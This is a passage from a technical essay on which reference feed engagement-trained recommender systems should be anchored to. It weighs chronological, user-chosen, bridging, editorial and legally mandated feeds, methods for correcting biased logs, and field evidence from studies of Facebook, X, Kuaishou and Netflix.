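In the 2024 paper's example, Bob does not want his feed to show him conspiracy theories. If the system shows them anyway, he comes to believe them and wants more. His first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so a system that maximizes his satisfaction over more than two steps will lead him to believe the theories.

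Using Bob's initial preferences prevents this if the team records them in time. If he already believes the theories when the team first asks him, the system should keep showing them under the same rule. If he recovers by chance, the best policy under that rule is to draw him back into believing them. Asking him again later may not help, because he may repeat that he wants more. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. A penalty for changing preferences can therefore preserve the old recommender's effects on users, even if the team has discarded its policy.

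Comparing against no recommender works better for Bob, who returns to his earlier views as soon as the system stops. It would not help someone whose habit persists without the feed, since her "natural" preferences would include the habit.

The 2024 paper also proposes a stricter test, under which a policy is acceptable only if every version of the user rates it at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction passes, because his two selves disagree about everything else.

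The 2022 paper recognizes that earlier recommenders have already biased users, and it tries to "turn back time" by estimating what each user would have come to want if their feed had been random from the start. In the simulation, these estimates were generally somewhat less accurate than the model's other predictions. They also can't correct for anything that happened before the data begins. If someone joined in 2018 and the usable log starts in 2024, the method counts the effects of six years of recommendations as part of her original preferences. Someone who has used feeds since childhood may have no adult preferences from before she started using them.

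## Chronological, user-chosen and legally defined feeds as references

A random feed isn't tuned for engagement, but few people would want to use one. Other possible references already exist as products or legal requirements. Several services offer a chronological feed or let people choose topics, and laws in the European Union and California describe feeds that ignore a person's viewing history.

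### Criteria for a reference

A team could judge any candidate by five criteria:

- Nobody selected its recommendations for engagement. If someone did, the new policy inherits that tilt.
- It gives some probability to every item worth recommending, for every user, including someone who joined today. A policy with a KL penalty can never show an item that the reference rules out.
- Users would accept it as a reasonable starting point for their feed.
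- Neither creators nor the company can easily game it.
- It is good enough that staying close to it is worth something.

A random feed fails the last test badly. If one item in a thousand suits a user, a feed of only suitable items is at least 6.9 nats from the reference. With a limit of one nat, only about 22% of her feed could be suitable items. If half of the reference's items suit her, a feed of only suitable items can be within 0.69 nats of it.

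### Feeds in time order

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. It needs adjustment before it can serve as π_ref, because at any moment it gives the newest post a probability of one and every other post zero. A team could instead draw at random from the last day's posts by followed accounts.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested chronological feeds around the 2020 US election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023). From late September to late December, a randomly chosen group had a chronological feed and the rest kept their usual one.

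People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both services. Some of them spent more time elsewhere, and *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports increases of 36% on TikTok and 20% on YouTube. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Politically like-minded sources supplied 48.1% of the chronological feed and 53.7% of the usual one. The experiment found no significant effect on polarization, knowledge of the news or political participation.

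By these figures, a chronological reference would make the feed more polite and less reliable, but the comparison feed was unusual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible. In a separate dataset, they found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

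The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, so the chronological feed had about 69% more. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, the chronological feed would have had only about 29% more than Facebook's normal feed. This estimate is rough because the two datasets define untrustworthy sources differently and their periods do not match exactly, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

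Meta later withdrew the emergency changes, so an anchor to "the current recommender" would have preserved different behavior depending on whether a team copied the ranking system in December 2020 or a year later.

The extra untrustworthy content may also have done little harm to most people. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that average users saw little untrustworthy content and a small group saw most of it. Cutting exposure by about 70% for several months had no measurable effect on the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance.

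Chronological feeds are easy to game by posting often. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts, of which 99 post once a day and one posts 50 times. A random draw from the day's posts picks the busy account 34% of the time. Drawing an account first and then one of its posts reduces that to 1%. This small change removes most of the reward for flooding the feed.

A chronological reference also rules out every post from accounts the user doesn't follow. This would seriously limit a short-video service, where people expect to discover new creators, and it leaves nothing to show a new user who follows nobody.

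### What a follow list inherits

A feed in time order has no engagement score, but the list of accounts behind it may owe a lot to one. When someone discovers accounts through her feed, the chance that a particular account ends up on her list is roughly proportional to

(times the old recommender showed it) × (chance that she follows it when she sees it)

A follow list built from an old recommender's suggestions has the same form as weighted imitation of its exposure log, with follows in place of rewards. If the recommender showed one account six times as often as another, and a user was equally likely to follow either on sight, the first is about six times as likely to be on her list. Follows from other sources, such as a friend's suggestion, dilute the effect. In the invented feed, compulsive items made up 20% of recommendations before engagement tuning and 60% after. If half of a user's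 follows came from the tuned feed and were 60% compulsive, and the other half came from elsewhere and were 20% compulsive, a chronological feed would be about 40% compulsive.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this inheritance happens. The researchers ran an experiment with US users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. Participants reported whether they used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, or the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people finished the study.

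News organizations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts from entertainment accounts (51.6%, compared with 42.4%) and political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%). The algorithm also favored conservative posts somewhat more than liberal ones.

The next table shows the effects of switching, in standard deviations. A higher score for political attitudes means more conservative answers about policy priorities, the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine.

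| Outcome | Chronological to algorithmic | Algorithmic to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Political attitudes | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Following conservative accounts | Increased | No significant change |
| Party loyalty and hostility between parties | No significant change | No significant change |

Switching the algorithm off did not reverse its effects on attitudes. The estimate of +0.02 is precise enough that a reversal of 0.12 within seven weeks is very unlikely for the people who switched, but it does not measure whether attitudes would revert over several years.

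The follow lists are the likely reason. People who tried the algorithmic feed started following conservative activists, and those who left it kept the accounts they already followed. Gauthier and colleagues also examined what participants would have seen in chronological order. Among those who started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who then spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for people who stayed, a relative increase of 60%.

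That is a rise from about 15% to 24%, which multiplies the odds by 1.8. Political leaning serves here as a tracer of how much of an algorithm's tilt can pass into a supposedly neutral feed within two months. The figure does not measure harm, because being conservative does not make a post manipulative. The estimate is uncertain (confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5 points) because it depends on the minority of participants who installed a browser extension.

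People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may react to algorithms differently from those who had kept the default, which could also explain why switching the algorithm on had a different effect from switching it off. Reweighting the groups to match on age, education and other characteristics did not remove the difference, but Gauthier and colleagues could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

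A company could build a cleaner reference from users who have never had a ranked feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes one such group, nearly 2 million daily users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed without personalization in a long-running experiment. The paper uses this group as the baseline for measuring which politicians the algorithm amplified. These users built their follow lists mostly without help from the ranked feed, although other parts of the service may have suggested accounts. A company without such a group could start one with new users, but it would have to wait years for comparable lists. It could instead exclude follows that began with a recommendation, if its records show where each follow came from.

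Neither approach removes the old recommender's influence on what people post, a problem shared by every reference that draws on existing posts. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* argues that people seek attention and status, so they repeat whatever behavior an algorithm rewards. For example, someone who followed a cooking teacher in 2015, before the feed was ranked, may find that the teacher now posts arguments with other cooks because those posts get more engagement.

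### Choices on reflection

If follow lists carry old influences, a team might ask people directly what they want to see. The case for asking is that people's considered choices can differ from their clicks. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more chips or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach, but a host who judges only by consumption will refill it either way.

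Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. After each video, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. With probability p, the video appeals to the impulsive self, and the user watches the next one whether or not the reflective self wants to. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stop. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account that the user may keep watching after the reflective self wants to stop.

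The expected length of a session follows from these assumptions. The user watches 1/(1−q) videos that she wants, on average, and p/(1−p) more after she would rather have stopped. Suppose each wanted video is worth v to her, an unwanted one is worth nothing, and the time it takes to watch either would be worth 1 elsewhere. Her expected net benefit from a session is then

(v − 1)/(1−q) − p/(1−p)

The next table uses v = 2.

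| q | p | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 10 | 19 | −9 |
| 0.944 | 0.50 | 18 | 1 | 17 |

The second and fourth rows both describe sessions of 19 videos, so the service would record the same session length for both users, although one gains 17 times as much as the other. A team that raised p step by step would see sessions grow from 11 videos to 19. The user would then quit, because a session with a net benefit of −9 is not worth starting. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this pattern with heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

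The service in the model has only one goal, to make users happy. Better intentions would not fix its mistake, because the mistake is assuming that people prefer what they consume. In the model, impulsive appeal is also not always harmful, since a video can tempt someone and still be worth her time.

The model is a reason to base the reference on choices that people make away from the feed. Following an account mid-session takes one tap and may come from the impulsive self, while choosing topics in a settings menu is more likely to come from the reflective self. People may also overstate their interests when they reflect, for example by asking for documentaries they never watch. A reward based on later satisfaction could correct for that, because the reference sets only the starting odds of each recommendation.

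A team could use such choices by asking people for rough shares, such as 10% celebrity news and 90% everything else, and then penalizing only the part of the KL divergence that comes from changes in these shares. If the feed showed 40% celebrity news to a user who chose 10%, the penalty would apply to 0.31 nats, however the system chose among the individual videos. The team would need a reference probability only for each category, not for each of millions of items.

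If users set only each category's share of the feed, the reward still determines which items fill that share. If the reward includes watch time, the cooking share could fill up with videos of cooks arguing. Creators would also have a reason to label celebrity gossip as cooking, so the service would need to assign categories itself. Finer categories, including a separate one for arguments, would help with both problems but give users more settings to choose.

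Most people may never state a preference. In the X study, 24% of participants, all active users surveyed in 2023, said they used the chronological feed, which they had to choose over the default. They were slightly older, more often had a college education and used X more for news, so their choices are a poor guide to what everyone else would choose. Switching tabs is also much easier than filling in topic shares, which suggests that fewer than a quarter of users would fill them in without a prompt.

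According to the subtitle of Platformer's *How the chronological feed is making a comeback*, users mostly hate such feeds. But a quarter of X's active users choose one, which is hard to reconcile with that claim as a general rule. The lower time spent on Facebook and Instagram does not settle whether users dislike these feeds, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model people spend less time both when a feed gets duller and when it gets less compulsive.

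Custom feeds require less work from each person because someone with strong views about ranking builds a feed and others subscribe to it. Subscribing is a considered choice, but the builder may have tuned the feed for popularity, so the team would still have to examine how each feed works before using it as a reference.

### Bridging and editorial selection

A team could also design a ranking to reduce a particular harm. Bridging-based ranking favors posts that opposing groups both approve of. X's Community Notes applies a version of this idea to user-written corrections, which appear on a post only if raters who usually disagree find them helpful.

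Suppose 90% of one political camp and 10% of the other approve of one video, while half of each camp approves of a second. Both videos have an average approval of 50%. If the reference weights each video by the product of the two camps' approval rates, the second video gets 0.25 and the first gets 0.09, so the second is 2.8 times as likely to appear.

Bridging addresses division between groups, not lapses of self-control. If both camps enjoy the same celebrity feud at midnight and approve of it at the time, bridging would promote it. Approval ratings from the next morning would be a better input. The method also needs enough ratings from each camp, which a new video lacks, and organized raters could pose as members of the other side.

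The evidence that such designs change people is indirect. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which a browser extension moved posts with partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's feed. This affected how hostile people felt toward the other party, whereas switching X's own algorithm on or off did not. A ranking aimed at a specific harm can therefore affect hostility even when a switch to chronological order does not. However, the extension judged posts by their content, not by whether people from opposing camps approved of them.

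Editors can also provide recommendations that don't depend on clicks. Their main limitation is scale. *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* (Rijo, 2026) describes a complaint in which TikTok says that people in the United States uploaded more than 7 billion videos in 2025. That is about 19 million a day, so watching them all would take 19,000 editors, each watching 1,000 videos daily. An editorial feed can cover only a tiny part of such a catalogue. Editors also have to ignore audience figures, or the reference will still follow engagement.

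### A baseline that users have agreed to

Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, propose a legal rule that resembles an anchor. A platform could filter each user's feed as it liked, provided the result stayed close to a baseline feed for that user. The baseline is drawn, uniformly at random by default, from a pool of content the user has agreed to see, such as posts by friends and pages she follows. The platform may add advertisements and suggested posts from outside the pool as long as the whole feed stays close to the baseline.

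The test, which builds on Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, asks whether the two feeds would lead people to noticeably different decisions. An auditor creates artificial users, so no private data is necessary. For each one, the auditor obtains a filtered feed and a baseline feed of m posts, fits the same statistical model to both, and compares the fitted parameters θ₁ and θ₂. The platform fails if, for any of these users,

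(θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀ · I · (θ₁ − θ₂) > (2/m) · χ²_r(1−α)

Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one post reveals about the parameters. The auditor computes it at both estimates. The number of parameters is r, and α is the accepted rate of false alarms. The threshold on the right comes from the chi-squared distribution, which is commonly used to test whether a difference could be due to chance.

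For small differences, the left side is about twice the KL divergence between the fitted models, so a feed passes the audit if it stays within roughly χ²_r(1−α)/m nats of the baseline. With one parameter, α = 0.05 and feeds of 100 posts, this limit is about 0.04 nats.

Suppose the parameter is the share of compulsive posts, which is 20% in the baseline feed. With 100 posts, a filtered feed passes if no more than 31% are compulsive. With 1,000 posts, the limit falls to 23.5%. If the auditor's model describes only political content, the compulsive share could rise to any level without affecting the result. The choice of model, which Cen and colleagues leave to the regulator, therefore matters as much as the choice of baseline.

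They show that the rule need not reduce the platform's reward much. In the earlier paper, Cen and Shah explain that a platform can keep its full reward if it has enough freedom to change features of the feed that the reward does not depend on. A company that earns money from the feature the audit measures would have less of this freedom.

The framework gives users more say, as intended, but does not protect them from their own choices. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that if someone likes conspiracy theories, her baseline contains them and the filtered feed generally must too. They recommend using other rules alongside this one. Their baseline pool also depends on follow lists, so, like a chronological feed, it can inherit the old recommender's influence.

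*Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) similarly uses a reference feed that reflects an agreement between the consumer and the provider. An explicit agreement could exclude accounts that the consumer followed on impulse, although few people read existing user agreements.

### Feeds defined by law

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Profiling means automated use of personal data to assess or predict aspects of a person, such as interests or behavior. The platform may also keep a personalized feed.

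California's SB 976 goes further for minors by barring services from giving anyone under 18 a personalized feed, which the law calls an "addictive feed", without verified parental consent. According to Rijo, one parental tool must limit these feeds to one hour a day unless the parent changes the setting, and another must let the parent make a non-personalized feed the default. Posts from accounts that a minor has expressly asked to see do not count as an addictive feed, as long as the service does not use other information about the minor to rank them.

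Both laws restrict what a policy may depend on. If x and x′ describe two people who differ only in their viewing history, the feed must satisfy

π(a|x) = π(a|x′)

Cen and Shah's audit suits this kind of rule. An auditor could give the algorithm two artificial users with different histories and check whether their feeds differ.

The equation does not determine the probabilities. A random feed, an editor's selection and a list of the day's most watched videos all satisfy it. The most-watched list shows why neither law defines a safe reference. Suppose 60% of the videos in the current personalized feed are compulsive, and people click on 30% of compulsive videos and 20% of valued ones. A ranking that uses nobody's profile and shows videos in proportion to total clicks would then be 69% compulsive, which is worse than the personalized feed.

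| Feed without profiling | What sets an item's probability |
|---|---|
| Newest posts from followed accounts | The follow list and how often each account posts |
| Most watched today | Everyone's engagement, and what the old system showed |
| Random selection | How many items each creator uploads |
| Editors' selection | The editors' judgment |

A company would usually have a commercial reason to show the most watched list to people who follow nobody. A regulator who wanted to use the legal option as a reference would also have to require that the ranking not use other people's engagement data. Even then, the follow list would keep some of the bias from the earlier engagement-optimized feed.

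The California law is in force while the platforms challenge it. After Judge Davila's "mirror" ruling in August 2026 and a second refusal to block the law, Meta, Google and TikTok appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that the state responded on October 6, arguing that personalized feeds are habit-forming and harm children. The appeal was still pending in early November, when Rijo reported that TikTok had to comply in the meantime. From January 2027, services must also check whether their California users are adults. Courts had already blocked other parts of the law, including limits on notifications at certain hours and a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default.

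Some opponents of the law argue on behalf of teenagers rather than the companies. Mackey (2026) describes a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*. The groups argue that the law cuts young people off from other users' speech by denying them tools for finding it. A teenager with an unusual interest may know nobody who shares it, and she won't meet new people through a feed of accounts she already follows.

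That objection is stronger against a ban than against an anchor. A ban denies her the personalized feed unless a parent agrees. An anchor penalizes departures from an unpersonalized reference, so it still allows personalization where the reward justifies it, as long as the reference gives every post a nonzero probability.

### Combining references

None of these candidates meets all five criteria, as the table shows. The judgments are approximate and assume a large video service.

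| Reference | Free of engagement selection | Covers all users and items | Acceptable to users | Hard to game | Worth staying near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts | Partly | No | To some | If each account counts equally | Partly |
| Stated topic shares | Mostly | With a default | Probably | Partly | Untested |
| Bridging | Depends on the ratings | Only rated items | Unknown | Partly | For divisive content |
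| Editors' selection | Mostly | No | Varies | Mostly | For what it covers |
| Most watched | No | Only items with views | To many | No | No |

A team can combine several. Suppose the reference picks one of its components at random, choosing component k with probability w_k. The mixture then gives every item at least w_k times the probability that component k gives it, and it follows that

KL(π‖π_mix) ≤ KL(π‖π_k) + log(1/w_k)

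A reference policy might choose videos from the user's stated topics 60% of the time, from followed accounts 30% of the time and at random 10% of the time. A policy that always used the followed-accounts component would have a KL divergence of at most 1.2 nats from this mixture. The random component gives every video a nonzero probability, so the trained policy can still recommend an unknown creator if the reward is high enough. A separate filter would still have to remove fraudulent and violent videos.

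The weights also need a justification, because a company could give the most-watched list a weight of 90% and call the result a mixture of user choice and popularity, even though the feed would keep most of its old bias toward engagement.

### Whether a reference can be neutral

One objection to looking for a neutral reference is that every ranking favors someone. Time order favors people who post often, and random selection favors people who upload a lot. Follow lists favor accounts that were already popular, and bridging disadvantages minorities whose views the larger groups reject. A company might therefore argue that its current recommender is as good a reference as any.

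A reference can be neutral toward one goal without being neutral toward all of them. Chronological order favors accounts that post often, but it is neutral toward engagement in a way that a ranking by predicted watch time is not, because it does not select posts to keep people watching. The argument against anchoring depends on whether the reference already contains the bias that the team wants to remove.

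Because these feeds still have biases, a reference should be held to a weaker standard than neutrality. It is defensible if the team can state its rule and give reasons for it that users could accept, and if outsiders can check whether the feed follows it. These conditions make faults easier to correct. For example, the rule for a chronological feed shows that it favors accounts that post often, and giving each account equal weight removes that bias. A recommender with billions of fitted parameters has no such rule to inspect, so a team has to discover its biases by experiment.

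People will still disagree about which reference is defensible. In the Twitter audit, ranking by readers' own preferences reduced anger, partisanship and hostility, but such a ranking could also show people less from the other side. Some would see that as respecting readers' choices, while others would want a ranking that bridges the two sides. A parent and a teenager may also disagree about the same feed. Choosing a reference therefore involves judging whose preferences should count, and a team that anchors to its current recommender also makes that judgment, in favor of whatever its past users clicked on.

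## Training toward another reference when only engagement logs exist

A team can choose a new reference on principle, but its training data still comes from the old recommender. Suppose the team picks a mixture of users' stated topics and followed accounts. To train a policy near that mixture, it needs to know how people respond to the videos the mixture favors, which the old recommender may rarely have shown. It also needs to estimate how the new policy would perform before deploying it.

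### Reweighting the log

The standard correction is the reweighting that YouTube used. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, write the estimate of a policy's average reward as

V(π) ≈ (1/n) · Σ_i [ π(a_i|x_i) / π_b(a_i|x_i) ] · r_i

The estimate is right on average if the team knows π_b and if π_b gives some probability to everything the new policy would show.

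For broad categories, the weights are moderate. If a new policy cuts the compulsive share from 60% to 20%, each compulsive record counts as a third of a record and each valued record counts as two. By a common rule of thumb, the team needs about 1.7 times as many records as it would if it had logged the new feed.

Single videos are harder. Suppose 60% of the 10,000 recommendations in a log were celebrity feuds, nearly all the rest were cooking lessons, and about one was a sign-language course. The new policy would show feuds 20% of the time, cooking lessons 70% and the course 10%. The reward is 1 if the user says the video was worth her time, which happens for 20% of feuds, 70% of cooking lessons and every showing of the course. The new policy's true average reward is 0.63.

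Each record of the course has a weight of 1,000, so it adds 0.10 to the estimate. The table shows what the team would conclude if the other videos performed exactly as expected.

| Records of the course in the log | Chance | Plain estimate | Self-normalized estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.83 | 0.69 |

The self-normalized version divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which removes much of the error. A doubly robust estimate starts from a model's predicted rewards and corrects them with the weighted records. It is unbiased if either the logging probabilities or the predictions are right. But the predictions are also least reliable for videos the old system rarely showed.

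*Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) reports that Netflix checked the self-normalized method against 11 live tests that removed rows of titles from the home page. The method's estimates explained 82% of the variation in how much engagement fell across the tests. This is good evidence that the method can estimate engagement after modest changes to the current page, but weaker evidence that it can do so for a policy that would fill the page with titles people have seldom seen.

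Weights also multiply over time, so over a sequence of ten recommendations the factor of 1.7 becomes about 165. Chen and colleagues warn that the variance "can be huge", so at YouTube they ignored the fact that two policies lead users into different states. This made training practical, but this correction will miss a habit that builds up over many sessions. They also had to fit a neural network to estimate π_b, because some of the recommenders behind the log always picked the same video in a given situation. If the network estimates a rare video's probability at twice its true value, the video's weight is half what it should be.

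Reweighting the log doesn't change the reward. If the log records only clicks, reweighting can only estimate how many clicks the new policy would get. A team that cares about something else has to measure it, usually with surveys.

### Showing some videos on purpose

A team can avoid huge weights by choosing some exposures itself. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes such an experiment on Kuaishou's app. For about two weeks in spring 2022, the app sometimes replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583, without telling users. The released data cover 27,285 people and include 1.19 million random exposures, about 0.4% of the total, alongside 322 million ordinary ones from a full month.

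Each person saw about three random videos a day in an app that people used for about two hours a day on average, so the harm to each user was probably small. The random pool also covered few of the app's videos, since the ordinary log contains 32 million, over 4,000 times as many. Each video in the pool had about 156 random exposures, enough to estimate its overall click rate to within about eight percentage points but not to learn who likes it. Giving all 32 million videos that many random exposures would take about 5 billion exposures.

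*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) works out how to use exposures more efficiently. Uniform random selection is the best protection against the worst case if the team knows nothing about the rewards or the policy it will evaluate. Otherwise it is wasteful. In a simulation with 10,000 items, 1,000 records from a policy that favored items with high predicted rewards were as informative as 100,000 collected by uniform selection.

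If the team knows the target policy π_t and the chance μ of a positive response to each item, the best logging policy is

π_log(a|x) ∝ π_t(a|x) · √μ(a,x)

The first factor raises the logging rate of items the target would show often. The second raises it for items with high rewards, because a positive response to a rarely logged item gets a large weight and makes the estimate erratic. Suppose one item has a 90% chance of a positive response and another has 10%. If the target shows the better item 90% of the time, the team should log it 96% of the time. If the target shows it only 10% of the time, the team should log it 25% of the time, a compromise between reward and coverage.

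The choice of reward affects what users see while the team collects data. Suppose the target feed is 20% compulsive and, as in the earlier example, people click on 30% of compulsive videos and 20% of valued ones but would endorse only 6% and 18%. The formula gives a logging feed that is 23% compulsive if the reward is a click and 13% compulsive if it is an endorsed click. With endorsed clicks, people therefore get a better feed during the experiment than they would under the target. Douglas and colleagues prove that the best logging policy always yields at least as much of the measured reward as the target does.

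Chosen exposures can backfire if the production system learns from them. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., promoted videos of celebrities urging people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks afterward. Luo and colleagues attribute the increases to the recommender, which had underestimated how much many users liked celebrity videos and showed them more of these videos once it had their responses. A team gathering data for a new reference should therefore keep responses to its chosen exposures out of the production model's engagement training.

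### Subtracting the estimated tilt

The team could also correct the old policy itself. Dividing out the engagement tilt recovers the starting policy:

π_0(a|x) ∝ π_b(a|x) · exp(−e(x,a)/α)

The following result is derived from this formula, not from any published experiment. Training toward the corrected reference gives the same policy as keeping π_b as the reference and subtracting (β/α)·e from the reward. The correction is therefore equivalent to a penalty on engagement, which the team can apply without building a new reference.

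The result depends on how well the team estimates the tilt, which is ln 6 in the running example. The last column adds a reward that favors valued items by r/β = ln 2.

| Estimated tilt | Compulsive share of corrected reference | Compulsive share after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 43% |
| ln 3 | 33% | 20% |
| ln 6 | 20% | 11% |
| ln 12 | 11% | 6% |

An estimate of ln 3 leaves the reference at 33% compulsive, not 20%, but this is still far better than no correction.

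The team cannot determine α from the log alone, because for every value it tries, some starting policy would have produced exactly the same π_b. It needs outside evidence, such as an older model or a group of users who never had a ranked feed. Records of past training would also help, since the tilts from successive rounds add up.

A more serious problem is that people also ignore videos because they are dull. Suppose dull videos make up 1% of the current feed, and engagement tuning has cut their odds relative to valued videos by a factor of 20. Removing the whole tilt would reduce the compulsive share from 60% to 14% but raise the dull share from 1% to 29%. The team would do better to subtract only the part of engagement that users do not endorse, which again requires surveys.

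Neither reweighting nor tilt removal can recover videos that the old system never showed. The logs contain no records of them to reweight, and tilt removal multiplies their probability of zero, which leaves it at zero. Random exposure can recover them, but only if they are in the pool.

All three methods also rely on people who have already used the old system. Someone who has watched videos about celebrity feuds every night for three years might skip a sign-language course that she would have enjoyed when she first joined. How much this matters depends on how far feeds change people's tastes, and the evidence on that is weak. New users are the closest available substitute for people unaffected by a feed, though many bring habits from another app.

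### Two penalties at once

Given these gaps, a team may not want to abandon the production recommender completely. It could use one penalty toward production, for reliability, and another toward a chosen reference π_c that reflects its view of a good feed:

maximize E[r] − β_1·KL(π‖π_b) − β_2·KL(π‖π_c)

Let β be the sum of the two penalty strengths and w = β_1/β the share that belongs to production. Both divergences average log π over the new policy's choices, so they combine into

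β · Σ_a π(a|x) · log( π(a|x) / [ π_b(a|x)^w · π_c(a|x)^(1−w) ] )

Apart from a constant, this is a single KL penalty toward a weighted geometric mean of the two references. The usual solution then gives

π*(a|x) ∝ π_b(a|x)^w · π_c(a|x)^(1−w) · exp(r(x,a)/β)

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves this result for any number of references. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) notes that that paper's experiments used only two references, but this design needs only two.

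If π_c has no engagement tilt, the combined reference keeps a fraction w of production's tilt. The next table assumes π_c is 20% compulsive and again uses a reward of ln 2 in favor of valued items.

| Weight on production (w) | Compulsive share of combined reference | Compulsive share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 49% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 28% | 16% |
| 0 | 20% | 11% |

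If one reference rarely shows a video, a geometric mean usually gives that video less probability than a mixture that picks one reference at random. The sign-language course has a probability of 0.01% under production and 10% under π_c. With equal weights, the geometric mean gives it about 0.3% before rescaling, while the mixture gives it 5%. The geometric mean excludes any video that has zero probability under either reference, so each reference should include a small random component.

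### Direct limits on harm

A team with one main concern can limit it directly, for instance by requiring that compulsive videos make up at most 20% of the feed, and otherwise stay close to production. By the standard method for constrained optimization, the solution is

π*(a|x) ∝ π_b(a|x) · exp( (r(x,a) − λ·h(a))/β )

Here h is 1 for compulsive videos and 0 for others, and λ is just large enough to meet the limit. The team doesn't have to estimate α, because it can raise λ until the measured share is low enough.

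The team still has to recognize compulsive videos. Suppose its classifier catches 80% of them, and 48% of the current feed is flagged, 12% is compulsive but missed, and 40% is valued. If the team limits flagged videos to 20% of the feed and the other videos keep their relative proportions, the missed ones grow to 18%. The feed then appears to meet the limit but is 38% compulsive. A limit on what happens to users, such as how many exceed the viewing time they had chosen, is harder to evade but takes longer to measure.

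### Moving the reference in steps

The team could lower w from 1 to 0 in four steps and collect new data after each. This also reduces the weighting problem. The course is 1,000 times as likely under π_c as under production, but each step raises its probability by a factor of only about 5.6, ignoring rescaling, so the responses collected at one step are usable evidence about the next.

Each step needs a long test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, reports that the effect of a ranking change on daily social media use takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the remaining gap halves each month, a two-week test captures a little over a quarter of the effect and a three-month test captures seven eighths. Four steps of three months each would take a year.

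The workshop participants agreed that effects rarely reverse direction over time. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched decisions made after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But the participants named changes to content quality as an exception, and moving away from engagement often changes content quality. When YouTube demoted videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months. When Facebook removed some quality signals for a group of users, those users were more active after one month but less active after two years.

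A team that judged each step by two weeks of watch time could therefore reverse it too early. Even the longer tests mostly measured use of the service, so the team would also have to ask people at each step whether their feed had improved.

Chen and colleagues decided against methods that limit each policy update, because videos and user behavior change so quickly that the policy has to change a lot too. During a year-long transition, the production model would have to keep learning about new uploads. If it learned from engagement, its tilt toward engagement could grow while the team was reducing the model's weight.

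### Field tests of other targets

Several recent live tests used a signal other than engagement in ranking, though none moved far from the production system. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked users how well a video matched their interests. A small model predicted the answers, mainly from the existing ranking model's predictions, and Meta added its score as an input to the ranking.

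In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another team at Meta, asked people how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. They then promoted videos predicted to get a high answer and demoted those predicted to get a low one. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) also reports gains in seven-day retention, time in the app and satisfaction from training on questionnaires.

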